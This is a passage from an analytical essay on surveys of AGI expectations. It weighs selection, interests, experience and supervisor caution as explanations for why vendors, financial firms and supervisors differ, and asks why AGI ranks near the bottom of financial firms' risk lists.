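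The dispute helps little in judging the laboratories' forecasts. A leader who wants to raise money has a reason to say that AGI is near, as does one who wants protective rules, and one who is sincerely frightened will say it too. Readers therefore can't infer a leader's motive from an early date.

### What to look for in survey data

Better evidence would come from situations in which strategic reporting, motivated belief and selection lead to different answers.

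| | Strategic reporting | Motivated belief | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors answer in public instead of in confidence | Earlier dates in public | Little difference | Little difference |
| The survey pays for accuracy | Answers move towards true beliefs | Answers change little, unless the payment makes people reconsider | No change |
| Someone moves from a supervisor to a vendor | The public answer changes at once | The belief changes gradually after the move | The person already expected AGI early before moving |

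If strategic reporting or motivated belief affects forecasts, the dates respondents give for AGI should also vary with how much they have at stake. A company that earns all its revenue from AI should expect AGI sooner than one that sells AI as a sideline, and a bank that has spent millions on AI should expect it sooner than one that has spent very little. Vendors should be most optimistic about the technologies they sell. If customers began postponing purchases to wait for AGI, vendors should give later dates.

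Spending alone would be weak evidence, since a bank may spend more on AI because it expects AGI. Following the same people as they change jobs would be more informative, but it would take years. A quicker check is to compare vendors with people who know as much about AI but have nothing to sell. If both groups give the same dates, vendors' interest in selling AI probably doesn't explain why they expect AGI early.

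## Testing interests against other explanations

Most financial firms use AI but don't sell it, so they are a useful comparison group for vendors. If selling AI were the main reason for expecting AGI early, the figure for firms should have been clearly lower than the figure for vendors. The two were almost the same, at 50% for firms and 51% for vendors, compared with 28% for supervisors.

Interests and selection could both still matter. People who work with AI a lot may also expect more from it because of what they have seen it do, and supervisors may be slower than others to commit to any forecast. All of these could be true at once, so it helps to ask how much of the 22-point gap each could explain.

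### Sellers and buyers

A simple sales motive is a poor explanation for the views of banks that buy AI. A bank gains nothing in negotiations with a supplier by believing that the product will soon be indispensable, and a bank that thought AI overrated could save money by buying less of it. Similarly, experts who worked in the AI industry did not predict systematically faster progress than others on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

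Vendors' and financial firms' figures are nearly equal, but the difference between them has a margin of error of about 10 points, so an interest in selling AI could still have a moderate effect on vendors' answers. Financial firms' own motives, such as fear of falling behind, might also happen to raise their figure by as much as the interest in selling raises the vendors'.

A more serious possibility is that financial firms get their forecasts from their AI vendors. The vendors' interest would then explain both groups' figures, and the agreement between them would show only that vendors had persuaded their customers. But supervisors hear from some of the same vendors. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 65% of supervisors and 63% of firms run internal workflows on outside companies' foundation models. For this explanation to hold, vendors would have to reach supervisors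 less often or be less persuasive when they do.

Selection of respondents could also make the two groups agree. If AI champions answered for many of the firms, as the Centre suspects, they would share the enthusiasm of the AI start-up founders, and the two groups would give similar answers whether or not one sold to the other.

The tie also fits poorly with the experience explanation. Vendors build AI products and should have more experience with the technology than a typical bank, yet they are no more likely to expect AGI. But experience might raise expectations only up to a point that most firms in the sample have already reached.

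### The gap for ordinary technologies

Firms also gave higher figures than supervisors for familiar technologies. Odds are the simplest way to compare those gaps with the one for AGI, because percentages have less room to differ near the top of the scale. If one group is at 93%, for example, another can be at most seven points higher. The odds are the share that ticked a technology divided by the share that did not. For AGI they are 51/49, or 1.04, for firms and 28/72, or 0.39, for supervisors. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, where 1 would mean no difference.

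| Achieved or expected by 2030 | Industry | Supervisors | Gap | Odds ratio | 95% interval (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and predictive analytics | 93% | 80% | 13 points | 3.3 | 1.8 to 6.2 |
| Agentic AI | 90% | 65% | 25 points | 4.8 | 2.9 to 8.2 |
| AGI | 51% | 28% | 23 points | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| ASI | 32% | 24% | 8 points | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.4 |

The 51% for industry is the sum of the chart's rounded parts, as are the figures in the other rows. The intervals are calculated as if the respondents were random samples and about as many organisations answered each row as answered the one on AGI.

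Firms and supervisors disagree about AGI no more than they disagree about data analytics, an old technology whose prospects nobody has much to gain from exaggerating. Something other than salesmanship must therefore explain their disagreement about data analytics, and it probably affects their answers about AGI too. If it roughly triples the odds for every technology, no difference remains for a special interest in AGI to explain.

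However, a general wish to make AI look good could raise the figures in every row, including the mundane ones. The table therefore counts against a motive specific to AGI, but not against this broader one.

The totals also mix present use with forecasts, which could exaggerate the gap for tools that firms already have. Among respondents who did not say agentic AI had already been achieved, 86% of firms and 62% of supervisors expected it by 2030, an odds ratio of about 3.8. The same adjustment for AGI gives 47% of firms and 26% of supervisors, an odds ratio of about 2.5. The groups therefore differ in their forecasts as well as their present use, and the gap is still smaller for AGI than for agentic AI.

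Firms lead supervisors in using AI by about as much as they do in expecting AGI by 2030. The odds that a firm is at least piloting a technology are 2.7 times a supervisor's for classical machine learning, 2.3 times for generative AI and 2.8 times for agentic AI. The similarity may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if organisations that use AI also expect more of it.

The answers on superintelligence do not fit the pattern. If supervisors' odds of expecting it had again been 2.7 times lower than firms', about 15% of them, or 17 authorities, would have expected it, but 28 did. Any explanation in which supervisors are simply more doubtful about everything must account for the 11 extra authorities. However, these answers are a poor test if some supervisors did not clearly distinguish superintelligence from AGI.

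### Supervisors' reluctance to commit themselves

The best evidence of general caution among supervisors is that 52% of them answered "too early to tell" or "don't know" when asked about AI's effect on competition in finance, compared with 24% of firms.

A difference like that could account for most of the AGI gap. Suppose the AGI row also had an option for the undecided, and the same shares of each group chose it, 52% of supervisors and 24% of firms. The 28% of supervisors who expected AGI would then make up 58% of those who gave a definite answer, and the 50% of firms that expected it would make up 66%. The gap between the two groups would be eight points instead of 22.

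This is only an illustration. Supervisors cannot have been so hesitant in every row, because 65% of them ticked agentic AI, which leaves at most 35% undecided about it. They may have been more willing to commit to an answer about a technology they could see firms using. The AGI question seems closer to the competition question, because both concern a future nobody has yet observed.

Officials may also answer "too early to tell" because they lack data, rather than because they are cautious by temperament. Few authorities collect data on AI in their markets, and an official without data is right not to guess. If so, better information would change their answers, which would not happen if they were cautious by habit.

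### How far use of AI could explain the gap

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance classed 40% of firms but only 20% of supervisors as advanced adopters, meaning they had moved past pilots and were using AI widely. In total, 81% of firms and about 52% of supervisors had adopted AI at some level, including pilots.

The broader measure of AI use gives a rough upper limit on how much of the 22-point gap between firms and supervisors use alone could explain. The estimate assumes that firms and supervisors that use AI are equally likely to expect AGI, and that the same is true of those that don't use it. Use would explain the most if no organisation without AI expected AGI. About 62% of users would then have to expect it to produce the firms' 50%, and the same rate would give 32% for supervisors. Use would therefore explain 18 of the 22 points.

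Assuming a narrower gap between users and non-users gives a much smaller effect. If 56% of users and 26% of non-users expected AGI, firms would again be at 50% but supervisors would be at 42%, so AI use would explain only eight points of the difference. The measure of use is crude because it describes the organisation, not the respondent. An official at an authority without any AI may regularly use a chatbot at home.

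### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A much wider gap separates the staff of a leading AI laboratory from the general public. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

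A system could make such a discovery and still be very bad at most jobs, so this is not a forecast of AGI. The 91% therefore isn't directly comparable with the Cambridge vendors' 51%, because the two groups answered different questions. The result is useful here because it compares people who have both an unusual stake in AI and unusual experience of it with people who mostly have neither.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a summary for Korean software developers, details how the two samples differ. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the public sample from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its own staff, from every department, without weighting. Half of the public sample answered about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 39% comes from roughly the other half. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults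 in September and got 44%.

Only the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left them out. Counting them as people who did not expect a discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap with staff. Giving staff the same option would hardly have narrowed the gap. Even if 21% of staff had chosen it, all of whom had otherwise said yes, 89% of the rest would still have expected a discovery.

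Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But among those who used AI in their jobs, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. The researchers also fed each person's answers into an economic model, which gave median growth of 17.1% for the American economy in 2030 from the staff's answers and 5.4% from the public's. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about time saved contributed most to that difference.

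Daily work at Anthropic is unusual. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the AI agents that staff directed interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything those agents produced would have taken non-technical staff half their working week. People who work like this have good reason to think that AI could soon do much of their job. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers.

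Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result. It published the survey ten days before filing to sell shares to the public, and its *Announcements* page gives 10 November as the start of its roadshow, the meetings at which a company presents itself to investors. The explanation from experience also suits the company, because it implies that other people would come to agree if they used the product enough. But a forecast that AI will take over most of people's work and raise unemployment is an unlikely way to promote the product. The researchers stress that the staff's answers are not the company's plans or its official outlook.

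The staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do today and differed only about the future, which the experience explanation does not easily explain. If daily use had shown the staff abilities that outsiders miss, they should also have rated present systems more highly. Perhaps seeing several generations of models teaches people how quickly the technology improves, and this matters more than knowing what the latest one can do. But motivated belief would produce the same pattern, since wishful thinking is easier when there are no facts yet to contradict it.

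Comparing Anthropic's staff with the public cannot separate the effect of experience from that of interest, because the staff differ from the public in both. They may also know about unreleased models, and they chose to work there. For selection alone to raise the share expecting such discoveries from 39% to 91%, people who expect them would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up at Anthropic. A ratio that large may be plausible, because the company employs a tiny fraction of the workforce and few people would apply to a frontier laboratory if they thought AI was about to stall.

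Anthropic is well placed to run a better test. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Asking those employees for their forecasts before and after they adopt a new tool would show whether experience changes their expectations. Because each person would be compared with their earlier self, differences in who chooses to join the company would not affect the result. Comparing the forecasts of staff who hold many shares with those of similar staff who hold few would give some evidence about the effect of financial interest. Anthropic's *Economics* page also lists a note called *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*. That title is a causal claim, which a comparison between staff and outsiders at a single moment could not establish.

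### Experience and expectations outside the laboratories

More experienced AI users do not seem to expect faster progress than less experienced ones. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports a survey in which users of Anthropic's assistant had "strikingly consistent" expectations about the pace of progress, regardless of experience. However, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which linked the survey answers to usage records, finds that expectations vary with how people use Claude. The kind of work people give to AI may therefore matter more to their expectations than their experience with it.

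Everyone in that survey used Claude, however, so it provides no evidence on what happens when somebody starts using AI. That is the change that would matter most for supervisors, about a quarter of whom use no foundation model.

Insiders and outsiders also differ in surveys that no AI company ran. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed American adults and AI experts in 2024 and found the experts far more positive about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. Anthropic's result is therefore unlikely to come only from the way the company ran its poll. Pew's experts still had careers in the field, though, and people can be positive about AI without expecting it to advance quickly. Both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax, which would be a surprising answer from experts who mainly wanted to protect their industry.

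The gap does not appear on every question. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether computers could have subjective experience, Caviola and Saad cite a larger study in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance that such systems would exist. Researchers know far more about AI than the public does, but they learn little from their daily work about whether a machine can feel anything. The result therefore fits the idea that professional experience separates the groups only where it is relevant. It also fits an explanation based on interests, because few companies sell a product that depends on the answer.

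### Who goes to an AGI conference

Researchers noticed that selection affects AGI forecasts long before there was much money in the subject. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey compared people who had attended AGI conferences with the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median date for an even chance of machines that could do most human professions was 2040 among conference-goers and 2050 among the top authors. The typical conference-goer gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of such machines being built, while the typical top author gave 50%.

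The ten-year difference in dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 72 conference-goers and 29 top authors replied, some gave dates centuries away, and the two groups' average dates were only a year apart, at 2073 and 2072. It is much harder to attribute to chance the groups' disagreement about superintelligence, or the smaller finding that 46% of the conference-goers but none of the top authors thought copying a whole human brain into a computer was among the approaches likely to contribute most.

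Two earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom describe show a sharper contrast. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, attended by many of the field's founders, 41% said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave median dates of 2040 for a machine that could pass as human in conversation and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-level research. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain this contrast.

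Enthusiasm also affected who replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey. The response rate was 65% among the conference-goers, who had met the organisers, and 29% among the top authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The researchers pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. The two top authors among them expected human-level machines sooner than their group's median. Three replies are too few to show what the other non-respondents thought, but they show that people who ignore a survey are not always the sceptics.

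On average, the conference-goers put the chance that human-level machines would end in existential catastrophe at 24%, three times the top authors' 8%. People trying to sell a technology would be unlikely to say that. They seem to have gone to the conference because they took the idea of AGI very seriously, whether they expected good or harm from it. Caviola and Saad warn of the same selection problem in their own survey. Their 67 experts, only two of whom worked in industry, probably over-represent people who find digital minds plausible or important.

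### What the groups worry about now

The Cambridge survey responses about present risks provide another test of whether vendors shade their answers to protect their business. If they do, we would expect them to play down the faults of their own products.

| Named as a leading risk | AI vendors | Industry | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or unreliable outputs | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| Data privacy and protection | 65% | 74% | 80% |
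| AI-driven attacks (adversarial AI) | 35% | 50% | 57% |
| Cyber and operational resilience | 32% | 46% | 59% |

They do not do so consistently. False output is an embarrassing fault in an AI product, yet vendors named it nearly as often as supervisors did. The large gaps between the two groups concern attacks and the ability to keep operating through them, which are mostly problems for the organisation that runs the system.

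Differences in role explain this better than self-interest does. A vendor hears from clients whenever a product outputs a made-up fact, but it may never see an attack on a bank's network. A supervisor has to think about what happens if several banks go down at once. Firms' concern about both kinds of cyber risk falls between that of vendors and supervisors. If financial exposure determined the answers, firms should be the most worried, because they would pay most of the cost of an attack.

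Self-interest may still play some part. Vendors' products can give attackers a new way into a bank, and vendors were less worried than supervisors about dependence on suppliers like themselves. But firms were also less worried than supervisors about concentration (28% against 43%), and firms have no reason to protect their suppliers.

Vendors may also have named fewer risks than supervisors did. If each supervisor named at most five, their shares should add up to no more than 500%, but the published shares for ten of the risks add up to 552%. Some respondents must have been able to name more than five, or the percentages use a smaller base than the authors state. Across the nine risks with figures for both groups, the vendors' total is about a fifth lower than the supervisors'. Cutting the supervisors' 59% for cyber and operational resilience by a fifth to allow for this gives 47%, still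 well above the vendors' 32%.

Vendors who admit in confidence that their products generate false information are probably also giving their real forecasts for AGI in the same questionnaire, though those forecasts may be wrong or biased by their work.

### How the explanations compare

Deliberate sales talk is the weakest explanation. It does not easily explain why buyers agree with sellers, why the gap is as wide for data analytics as for AGI, or why vendors were candid about false outputs when nobody outside the research team could see their individual answers.

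Respondents may still sincerely hold beliefs that happen to suit their interests. Those beliefs would have to take the form of a general fondness for AI, shared by people who sell it and people who have staked budgets or careers on it. The Cambridge data cannot distinguish such fondness from enthusiasm unrelated to financial interest.

Selection very probably raised the figures for vendors and firms, as it did for AGI conference attendees and may well have for Anthropic's staff. But supervisors also volunteered, so selection explains the high figures for vendors and firms better than it explains the lower figures for supervisors.

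Use of AI probably accounts for part of the difference, perhaps eight points under the moderate assumption above. This explanation would be stronger if vendors, who have the most experience, had given a higher figure than firms did.

Caution among supervisors looks like the largest single cause, but the case for it depends heavily on their answers about competition, and their surprisingly high figure for superintelligence weakens it. The Centre could best help settle the question by publishing how many supervisors answered "don't know" about AGI, if the survey offered that option.

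## Why AGI ranks near the bottom of the risk list

About half of the firms and vendors in the Cambridge survey expected AGI by 2030, but only 10% of the firms and 5% of the vendors named it as a leading risk. It ranked 21st of 22 risks in the combined results. This low rank needs explaining, because a machine that could do every job in a bank would presumably cause problems for banks. Respondents may have been allowed too few choices to include it.

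### What "top five" meant

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance seems to have applied its "top five" separately to two lists of risks. The technical list includes false outputs and data privacy, and the systemic list includes market abuse and financial contagion. One chart calls AGI a "top 5 technical risk". Firms chose an average of 3.6 technical risks and 3.9 systemic ones, and no group averaged more than five on either list, which is also consistent with separate top fives.

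AGI was one of eight technical risks. If firms had picked their average of 3.6 risks at random, about 45% of them (3.6 divided by 8) would have picked each one.

| Technical list | Industry | AI vendors | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of risks chosen | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Share for each risk if choices were random | 45% | 43% | 53% |
| Share for the second-least-chosen risk | 36% | 30% | 46% |
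| Share for AGI | 10% | 5% | 13% |

Every group chose AGI far less often than random selection would predict. The second-least-chosen technical risk, dependence on vendors and open-source infrastructure, received more than three times AGI's share. The limit of five choices cannot explain this gap, because it applied equally to all eight items.

Many firms also had unused choices. At five each, the 342 firms that answered could have made 1,710 choices on the technical list, but they made 1,228, leaving 482 unused. A firm that chose at least one risk left at most four choices unused, so at least 121 firms had room for another. Only 33 firms named AGI, so at least 88 left it out when they could have added it without dropping another risk. Some of them may have stopped after naming the two or three risks they cared about most.

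The rank of 21st is less informative than the shares. It comes from merging two lists of different lengths, and an item is more likely to be chosen from a list of eight than from a list of 13. The two lists also add up to 21 risks, not 22, though the missing one could move AGI by only one place. Among the 21, AGI came last for vendors, second to last for firms (one firm behind financial exclusion) and third to last for supervisors. The executive summary therefore wrongly reports that all three groups ranked it 21st.

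### Expecting AGI and leaving it out

The low citation share would be less puzzling if the organisations that expected AGI were the ones that named it as a risk, but there were too few citations for that. Even if every firm that named AGI also expected it, the rest of those expecting it must have left it out:

share that expects AGI and leaves it out ≥ expectation share − risk citation share

Among firms, 50% expected AGI by 2030 and 10% named it as a risk, so at least 40% of all firms expected it but did not name it. That share would be 50% if none of the firms that named AGI expected it by 2030.

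| | Expect AGI | Name it as a risk | Expect it and leave it out | As a share of those who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 165 | 33 | 40% to 50% of the group | At least 80% |
| AI vendors | 69 | 7 | 46% to 51% | At least 90% |
| Supervisors | 33 | 16 | 15% to 28% | At least 52% |

So at least four in five of the firms that expected machines to match people at everything by 2030 did not count AGI among their leading risks. The Centre could replace these ranges with exact figures by cross-tabulating the answers to the two questions.

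Supervisors were the least likely to expect AGI but the most likely to name it as a risk, partly because they selected more risks overall. They named AGI 24% as often as they would have if they had picked risks at random. The figure for firms was practically the same, at 21%, but for vendors it was only 12%. Seven vendors named AGI, whereas about 13 would have if they had named it at the same relative rate as firms. With such small numbers, chance could account for much of that difference.

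A respondent can also name AGI as a risk without expecting it by 2030. Someone who gives it a 20% chance would not tick "expected" but might still find that chance alarming. If several of the 16 supervisors reasoned this way, even fewer of the supervisors who expected AGI considered it a leading risk.

### Why a likely event can rank low

Timing is the most obvious explanation. The Centre describes the risk answers as priorities "today", and few respondents thought AGI already existed. But some higher-ranked risks had not materialised either. Contagion and systemic risk, for example, worried 35% of firms and 42% of supervisors (26% and 35% in another chart), although no AI failure had yet set off a financial crisis. Perhaps respondents thought existing systems could cause one at any time, whereas AGI still had to be invented.

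Managers who rank risks usually have to decide where to spend money and attention. One simple way is to calculate how much loss they could prevent:

value of acting = *p* × *L* × *a*

where *p* is the chance that the event happens within the planning period, *L* is the loss if it does and *a* is the share of that loss that the organisation could prevent by acting now.

A hypothetical bank at the start of 2026 has a chatbot that gives customers wrong information about fees, which is certain to cost $1 million in compensation this year. Staff checks would prevent 80% of that cost. The bank's managers believe AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. They think its arrival would cost the bank $40 million in lost business, and that preparation could save 10% of this.

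| Planning period | Risk | Chance | Loss | Preventable share | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 only | Chatbot errors | 100% | $1 million | 80% | $800,000 |
| 2026 only | AGI | 2% | $40 million | 10% | $80,000 |
| 2026 to 2030 | Chatbot errors | 100% | $1 million | 80% | $800,000 |
| 2026 to 2030 | AGI | 50% | $40 million | 10% | $2 million |

A bank planning one year ahead should rank the chatbot far above AGI as a risk. Over five years, AGI should rank higher, even if the managers' beliefs about it are the same. Managers could therefore say they expect AGI by 2030 and still leave it off a list of this year's concerns without contradicting themselves.

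The reversal depends on the chatbot problem happening only once. If the bank faces the same loss every year, preventing it is worth $4 million by 2030, twice as much as preparing for AGI. A longer planning period would not raise AGI's rank much, because the total cost of the yearly errors keeps growing, whereas the probability of AGI cannot exceed 100%. Preparing for AGI would be worth more than preventing the errors only if AGI caused more than $80 million in losses, if its harm also recurred each year, or if the bank could prevent more of that harm. The risks at the top of the Cambridge list, such as privacy breaches and false outputs, mostly recur. Even a firm that plans to 2030 could therefore have good reason to rank AGI below them.

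Another manager might rank the risks by expected loss (*p* × *L*) and ignore what the bank can do about them. AGI would still come second in 2026, with an expected loss of $800,000 against $1 million for the top risk. By 2030 its expected loss would be $20 million, four times that of the recurring chatbot errors. The Centre's report does not specify how respondents were meant to rank the risks, so two people with the same beliefs could have given different answers.

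The size of *L* also depends on whose losses count. A bank can lose only what it has, but a supervisor must also consider losses to depositors and other banks. A supervisor and a bank manager could therefore reasonably rank AGI differently even if they agree on the probability. This might explain why supervisors named AGI slightly more often, unless the difference only reflects how many boxes each group ticked.

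### Asking about two periods

The best evidence that the planning period matters comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. In August and September 2025, shortly before the Cambridge survey opened, the Forum asked more than 1,300 people to rate the severity of 33 global risks from 1 to 7. About 38% of them worked in business, 24% in academia and 10% in government. They rated each risk twice, for the next two years and for the next ten.

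"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. Its severity score also increased by more than most, so the rise was not only due to other risks falling. Slow environmental changes rose too, with biodiversity loss going from 26th to second, while conflict over trade and other economic weapons fell from first to 19th. The same people can evidently consider a risk minor for the next two years and one of the most serious for the next ten.

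The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business* wrongly presented 30th place as the previous year's result, which implied that opinion had changed dramatically in 12 months. Both ranks come from the same survey, and AI's ten-year rank had risen by only one place since the year before.

The World Economic Forum also asked respondents to choose the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, compared with 30th in the two-year ranking, although only 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, chose it. A small group with strong opinions can lift a risk well up the list when everyone picks just one, whereas a ranking based on ratings of every risk also counts the low scores from the other 96%. The format can therefore move the same risk by 22 places, which is another reason not to read much into AGI's exact rank in the Cambridge survey.

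The comparison with AGI is imperfect because the Forum's item covers harm from any kind of AI. The Forum's respondents were also comparing AI with wars and extreme weather, and most of them do not work in finance. Still, AI's low rank over a two-year horizon closely resembles AGI's low rank in a question about current risks. If the Cambridge Centre had asked about the leading risks of the next ten years, AGI would probably have ranked higher.

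The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 118 financial firms to rate AI risks from 1 to 5, both at the time and as they expected them to be in three years. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the biggest current risks for firms and consumers were data privacy, data quality and data security. The firms expected the risks from dependence on outside suppliers, complex models and "hidden" models embedded in other products to increase most. Among risks to the whole financial system, they ranked cybersecurity first for both dates.

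On average, the firms expected risks to increase by 9% and benefits by 21%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the rating scale starts at one, and they don't necessarily mean that the firms expected benefits to outweigh risks. For example, if the rating for risks rose from 3.1 to 3.4 (about 10%) and the rating for benefits rose from 2.8 to 3.4 (about 21%), both would end up at the same level.

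When these firms looked three years ahead, they did not put a new danger at the top of their lists. Three years may have been too short, or managers may find it easier to extend present trends than to imagine a break in them. The published results mention no item for AGI, so they cannot show how its ranking would have changed. They are also out of date, since the two authorities have conducted a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

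The period until 2030 falls between the Bank's three years and the Forum's ten. A Cambridge respondent asked to rank risks "by 2030" might have answered like either group of respondents, so the Forum's result does not show that AGI would have ranked near the top.

### Harms that go by other names

Some respondents may have worried about what AGI would do but chosen a more specific risk from the list. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 51% of all respondents named the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting", in which staff could forget how to do a job after a machine takes it over. AGI would make that problem much worse. Attacks that use or target AI, named by 48%, would also become more dangerous as AI improved.

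A bank would probably enter a cyber threat in its risk register as a cyber risk, even if more capable AI caused it. According to UK Finance, a trade body for banks and other financial firms, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that advances in the most capable AI since December 2025 had increased risks to financial stability through cyber and operational weaknesses. In tests by the AI Security Institute, the latest models carried out multi-stage attacks with little human help. Anthropic identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software.

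The World Economic Forum explains AI's low two-year rank the same way, suggesting that respondents saw the harms as "still relatively distant" or as part of more current risks. Misinformation came second on the two-year list and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI contributes to both.

But the 21 risks in the Cambridge survey's charts include no separate item for some of the harms people expect from advanced AI, such as mass unemployment or a crash in the shares of AI companies. Executives do raise these concerns when they can answer in their own words. For the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), 57 firms wrote down the five risks that would have the greatest impact on the British financial system if they happened. The Bank collected the answers in January and February 2026, just as the Cambridge survey was ending, and 32% of the firms mentioned AI. Their concerns included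 high AI share prices and job disruption that could lead to high unemployment.

A Cambridge respondent with those concerns could have chosen contagion, but might equally have chosen AGI, the one item about a fundamental change in what AI can do. Since so few chose AGI, overlapping items seem to be only part of the explanation. The Bank's question also differed in asking executives about the impact of risks "if they were to materialise". This meant setting probability aside, which favours risks that are large but uncertain.

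The Centre could test how much the overlap matters by giving half of its respondents a list without the items on oversight and attacks. If AGI's share rose sharply on the shorter list, many respondents must have been counting its harms under those items.

### Seeing AGI as good news

People who expect AGI to be mostly beneficial have little reason to list it as a risk. Respondents to the Cambridge survey expected AI in general to help them. Greater efficiency was the benefit they most often expected by 2030, named by 73% of firms, 66% of vendors and 56% of supervisors.

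On other subjects, the supervisors' hopes and fears about AI were connected. Asked about financial inclusion (access to financial services for people who lack it), 49% expected AI to help, 12% expected it to make their task harder, and only 9% named exclusion as a leading risk. They were more pessimistic about resilience to cyber attacks and other technology failures, where 19% expected AI to help, 27% expected it to cause difficulties, and 59% named cyber and operational resilience among the leading risks.

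However, the connection is weak. More supervisors expected AI to support financial stability (22%) than to threaten it (13%), yet 42% named contagion and systemic risk. They evidently thought AI could be good for stability overall and still cause a crisis. A bank could similarly look forward to AGI and worry about it, so optimism alone should not have pushed the share citing AGI as a risk down to 10%.

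Optimism is a more plausible explanation for the vendors than for the other groups, because vendors build AI and named AGI as a risk least often. Yet most of them are small companies, and one would expect them to worry that AGI might replace their products. They may not have thought that far ahead.

### Risks that nobody can manage

Managers may also leave AGI out because they see nothing they can do about it. In the formula above, *a* would then be zero, and so would the value of acting, however large the loss. But people in finance regularly name risks they cannot prevent. A bank cannot stop a war, yet in the Bank of England's Systemic Risk Survey, 95% of firms named geopolitical risk and 81% put it among the three hardest to manage.

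The bank does know what a war might require, though. It can hold more capital, reduce its lending in the region and check that it complies with sanctions. Banks have no comparable experience with AGI, and a manager who can't picture a response may not think of it as a risk to be managed. This makes the explanation more plausible for AGI than for geopolitics, but no survey question tests it directly.

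A related explanation is that respondents see AGI as someone else's responsibility. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because supervisors named AGI more often than any other group, even though few of them have a mandate to watch for it. The explanation fits firms better. The three least-cited risks in the combined results were climate and resources (7%), AGI (9%) and financial exclusion (11%), all of which concern society more than any single company. Discussing such broad risks, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that respondents were concentrating on direct, near-term effects on firms' operations and on financial stability.

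Respondents may therefore have been thinking about different things when they answered the two questions. A manager could answer the 2030 question about the world in general and the risk question about the bank. AGI's placement may have encouraged this, because it was eighth in a technical list whose other items were faults and weaknesses in present systems, such as bias and poor data. Someone checking the list for problems in their own software would naturally pass over AGI.

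### A "yes" without much belief

The low ranking may need less explanation than the percentages suggest, because some respondents may have ticked "expected by 2030" with little conviction or with a loose definition of AGI.

A loose definition would explain both results, because it makes AGI easy to expect and also makes it sound harmless. Anyone who seriously expected machines to match humans at every task within five years would have to expect large changes in employment, competition and security, and would probably list at least one of those as a risk. They might still choose an item more specific than AGI, so leaving AGI out does not prove that a respondent did not seriously expect it.

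The differences between the groups fit this explanation reasonably well. Supervisors seem more reluctant than others to commit to forecasts, so those who ticked "expected" may have been surer or thought about it more. Among those who expected AGI, at most 48% of supervisors, 20% of firms and 10% of vendors could have named it as a risk, but the true shares could be much closer together.

The Centre could settle much of this by asking everyone who expects AGI how likely they think it is and what they would do differently if they were certain. If respondents who gave 90% named AGI as a risk no more often than those who gave 55%, weak belief would not explain why so few named it.

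Neither timing nor doubt about AGI's arrival can explain why respondents who thought it already existed would leave it off their list of risks. Nine vendors thought it existed, but only seven vendors named it as a leading risk, so at least two thought it had arrived and did not consider it a leading risk. They probably had a modest version of AGI in mind. We can't draw the same conclusion about firms, because 33 named AGI and only 26 thought it already existed, so all 26 could have named it.

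### Pragmatism or complacency

The Cambridge paper attributes AGI's low rank mainly to pragmatism about more immediate threats, citing the shares of respondents worried about data privacy (80%), false outputs (70%) and cyber threats (57%). These are the supervisors' answers, but the paper uses them to explain why firms and vendors expect AGI and do not fear it. The explanation still works for privacy and false outputs, which about two-thirds of the vendors named. It is weaker for cyber threats, because only about a third of the vendors had AI-driven attacks among their leading worries.

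Others believe that finance is complacent about AI more generally. The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that Britain's financial authorities "are not doing enough to manage the risks presented by AI", as quoted in CoinGeek's *UK AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*. It complained that the government had not brought any company under the special rules for critical suppliers more than a year after setting them up. The committee wanted the government to designate the important AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

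Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected part of this criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, denying that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Gerace (2026) reported in *Risks from AI adoption in UK financial sector are likely to increase* that the Bank warned the same day that AI risks would probably grow. The Bank said that British finance had yet to adopt the more advanced forms of AI but that adoption could accelerate significantly.

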